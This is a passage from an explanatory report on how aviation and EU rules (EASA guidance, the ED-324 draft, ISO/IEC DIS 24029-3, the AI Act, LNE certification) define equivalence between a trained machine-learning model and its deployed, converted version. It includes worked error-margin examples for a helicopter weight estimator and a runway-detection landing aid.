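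The rules on optimisation are less clear. At this stage EASA allows only optimisations that leave the model's behaviour and performance unaffected, and requires any others to go back to the training phase for verification. But its examples of allowable optimisations include fixed-point arithmetic and Winograd algorithms, which speed up image filters by using fewer multiplications. Both can change a network's outputs, and Jia and Rinard achieved their highest success rate against verified networks with a Winograd routine. "Unaffected" must therefore mean that any change stays within the tolerance from the first step, but EASA's objectives contain no figure for that tolerance and no method of choosing it.

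The suggested robustness tests include adversarial inputs for the trained model, but only edge cases and inputs from outside the intended domain for the inference model. Chen and colleagues had to search deliberately to find the inputs whose labels change on compilation. A company that follows the suggestions literally could test resistance to attack only on the trained model, which is not the version used in flight.

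Approval also doesn't carry over automatically to a new computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that any change to the platform or development environment requires analyzing which objectives the company has to reassess.

### ED-324: an exact copy or a close one

EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing a joint standard on machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. Their August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target, with about 1,800 comments from the first ballot still to resolve. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

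The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and don't change afterwards. It is also limited to functions at assurance level C or lower. The levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

The main requirement for deployment is "semantics preservation", which people who know the draft have interpreted differently. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) takes it to mean that the aircraft's computer should exactly reproduce the model's behaviour in the training software. This requires a complete description of the model, but ordinary model files can be ambiguous.

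Training libraries can differ, for example, in how they add padding, the extra border around a grid of values. In a pooling layer, Keras adds it only on the right and bottom, while PyTorch adds it equally on opposite sides. Suppose the layer keeps the larger value of each pair in the row 1, 9, 2, 3, 4. Keras pads one position on the right, so the pairs are (1, 9), (2, 3) and (4, padding), and the result is 9, 3, 4. PyTorch pads one position on each side, so the pairs are (padding, 1), (9, 2) and (3, 4), and the result is 1, 9, 4. More precise arithmetic wouldn't remove the difference, because the two libraries compare different pairs of values.

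*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes exact copying as possible but very laborious. Engineers would have to reproduce the order of every operation and the way the hardware rounds each result, and their work would apply to only one version of the training software. The paper, which Pagetti also worked on, treats the draft's objectives as open to interpretation and proposes a looser one, in which the copy may differ from the original as long as it meets every limit that the original met.

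Let R be the limit on some measure of error, ε the largest change in any output after conversion, and g the room that has to be left for that change. Then

trained model's error ≤ R - g implies deployed model's error ≤ R.

For the average absolute error, g is ε. One of the team's test cases was a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its average error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, so any copy whose outputs differ from the original's by at most 0.017 also meets the limit. R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain, was the strictest of the eight measures and allowed a change of 0.008.

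| Version of the weight estimator | Largest change in output | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |

The first of these versions ran on an embedded processor of the kind used in aircraft, and the others ran on a server. The two 16-bit floating-point formats had opposite results because BF16 keeps fewer significant digits.

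However, the formula for R² seems to permit too large a change. It assumes that the mean squared error can rise by at most ε² + 2ε|b|, where b is the model's average signed error. This is correct only if the conversion shifts every prediction by the same amount in the same direction. Suppose a model's two errors are +1 and -1, so b is 0, and the conversion makes them +1.1 and -1.1. The mean squared error rises by 0.21, but the formula allows for only 0.01. Using the average absolute error instead of |b| gives a safe limit, and on the published figures it lowers the permitted change from 0.008 to about 0.003. The 32-bit copy still passes easily, but the FP16 version becomes borderline.

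Once the designers have set ε, another team can check the copy by comparing the two models' outputs, without knowing the right answers. But Valot and colleagues measured the largest change only on test inputs, 4,288 of them for the weight estimator, so other inputs could produce a larger change. They leave a proof for all inputs to future research.

They read ED-324 to mean that a company that has shown semantics preservation need not repeat the original verification on the target. EASA's objectives, however, include repeated tests on the inference model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report a related concern from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that ED-324 concentrates on the development process instead of the deployed system. The concern is reasonable, because running the deployed version exposed the compiler and image-processing faults described earlier.

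### Both approaches applied to a landing aid

A landing system might use a small network to find the corners of the runway in a camera image, so that the aircraft can work out its position during the approach. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a research model of this general kind.

The network must first be eligible, which depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be. If it only advises the pilot, a failure might count as minor or major, and the network could fall within the scope of ED-324. If an autopilot relied on it to land, a failure could be catastrophic. That would put the network outside the scope of the standard's first issue, and EASA doesn't yet accept machine learning in functions at levels A and B.

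The company would start with an unambiguous description of the network, including the padding, since a layer padded on the wrong side could shift the corners. It would then set limits for each condition and compare the trained and converted models on the same images. The figures here are invented, in pixels:

| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on average error | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Trained model's average error | 1.5 | 3.2 |
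| Room for change | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Largest change after conversion | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Highest possible average error after conversion | 1.9 | 4.1 |

In clear weather, the comparison is enough to show that the converted model meets its limit on these images. In fog it isn't, because the change could push the error over the limit. The converted model may still be good enough, since 4.1 is a worst-case figure that applies only if every image changes by the maximum in the wrong direction. The company can check this by measuring the converted model's error on foggy images with known corner positions, which EASA's fifth objective already requires. It could also use a more precise number format. It would have missed the problem if it had compared the two models only in clear weather.

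Neither calculation covers the camera, but EASA's sixth objective does, because it requires the company to test the network with the sensors connected. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that under ED-324, too, the copy has to be checked after integration, because checking pieces of software or hardware separately can't establish how faithful it is.

Average errors also don't show what the network relies on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes showing at least that a model separates an image's content from its style and bases its predictions largely on the content. The researchers break the model's internal values into interpretable components. A company that used this analysis as evidence would have to repeat it on the converted model, because rounding changes those internal values too.

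### ISO's duties before and after release

The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 isn't specific to aviation. It recommends ("should") that a team use statistical methods at deployment to check that the system still meets the thresholds from validation after a change of arithmetic or software. In operation, it requires ("shall") the team to regularly collect data representative of actual use and test the system against the same thresholds, at intervals that depend on the risk.

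A team could therefore follow the standard, skip the check before release and discover the damage in production. The check should come before release for the landing aid, and even for the bracket factory, where a replay costs much less than a recall. A team that does check at deployment has to consider the change of arithmetic in each operation and any reordering of calculations.

ISO also requires teams during validation to test disturbances separately where possible and in meaningful combinations. If a team reuses those tests in production, it will have measurements of the combined effects of dim light, blur and processing changes, which studies of image pipelines mostly lack.

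### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both internal and in their surroundings.

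Article 9 requires testing before the system goes on the market or into service, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds the provider has defined in advance. Neither article requires these tests to run on production hardware or specifies how closely a test environment must resemble production. The Act does require the technical documentation to describe the hardware the system is meant to run on.

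The bracket classifier would probably be exempt, because sorting metal parts isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the classifier isn't a safety component. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 changes EU aviation law so that future aviation rules take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for this purpose. In June 2026 it released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations where the person in charge may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) took comments on the proposal until 12 August.

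The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its original text applied the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to them.

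Technical standards are supposed to turn "appropriate" and "consistently" into something testable. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that a provider who follows a European standard can claim a presumption of conformity with the matching legal requirement, but only once the EU's Official Journal has cited that standard. The one on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft. The German standards body's listing, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), dates the draft January 2027. (The summary there describes transparency instead of robustness, apparently by mistake, so it is no guide to how the draft treats different environments.)

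Bisconti and Galisai argue that such standards can't require identical outputs and should define reproducibility as measured properties staying stable under controlled variation. A laboratory would fix the software versions and random seeds for a baseline measurement, then vary them as they would vary in production, and report how much the results differ between runs and between machines. This resembles the comparison of failure rates described earlier, though somebody would still have to choose the equivalence margin.

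### Protecting and auditing the process

All this evidence is unreliable if somebody can tamper with it. In 2021, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advised organisations to protect their test environments as well as production. An attacker who can edit the stored photographs or the reference outputs can make a damaged model appear equivalent to the original.

LNE, a French testing and certification body, offers companies that develop machine learning a voluntary certificate, *Certification of processes for AI*, which covers design, development, evaluation and maintenance. Evaluation has to show before deployment that the system meets its specifications, and maintenance has to keep it meeting them afterwards. Auditors return after 12 and 24 months, and the company renews the certificate after three years. But LNE certifies the company's processes and sets no requirements for what the AI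 must do. A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has a procedure for testing releases, but not that any particular release is as robust in production as it was in development.

### How precise is "equivalent"?

| Text | Status in late 2026 | What production has to match | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Guidance | The trained model's outputs within a tolerance, and its listed properties | The company seeking approval |
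| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | The trained model, exactly or within a margin | The company seeking approval |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Draft | The thresholds from validation | The organisation, with a written justification |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, phased in | An "appropriate" level, held "consistently" | The provider |
| LNE certification | Voluntary | The specifications set before deployment | The developer |

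The only precise definition is exact copying, which few companies could afford. EASA's definition is the most useful of the others because it combines a comparison of outputs with repeated robustness tests, while Article 15's is the vaguest.

None of these texts gives a general figure for an acceptable difference. Bisconti and Galisai defend this omission in standards that cover every industry, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They suggest that each sector add its own figures. EASA's objectives for the inference model also don't state any required level of confidence, which is harder to defend. A company could report that its landing aid had an average error of 3.9 pixels in fog, just under the limit of 4.0, without showing how much that figure might change with another set of images.

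Most of the definitions also amount to common compliance, in which each environment meets its limit but the two may differ a lot. For example, the landing aid's average error in clear weather could double from 1.5 to 3.0 pixels, and the copy would still satisfy Valot and colleagues' definition. A team that wants equal robustness has to add its own equivalence margin.

The company seeking approval must always supply the evidence, even when it depends on someone else's chip or library. A large manufacturer can demand details from its suppliers, but a small one may have to rely on tests of the finished system. EASA's exemption from analyzing platform differences is therefore especially valuable to small companies.

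Small companies can compare the outputs themselves. Valot and colleagues used two free programs to turn one of their networks into C code, and comparing a few thousand outputs takes little computing. But they had to adjust the exported models by hand, and neither program could handle the weight estimator, so they rebuilt it in a specialised avionics tool. The labelled images of fog and snow, the conventional software certification and the documentation will probably cost a small company far more than the comparison. Supporting information and worked examples for ED-324 are not due until June 2027.

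Regulators have tried to limit the burden of compliance. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) calls for evidence in proportion to the risk, and the AI Act lets small companies simplify their technical documentation. But a company that sells in both Europe and the United States may have to demonstrate compliance twice, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the extra cost could keep machine learning off aircraft altogether.

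One successful application comes from Collins Aerospace, a large supplier. Its compact network suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot, who can ignore them. Collins deliberately chose this low-risk function and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would be enough, but the FAA did not relax its assurance requirements just because the network was one component of larger software. A small developer probably has the best chance of success with a similarly low-risk function, tested in full on the computer that will run it in flight.
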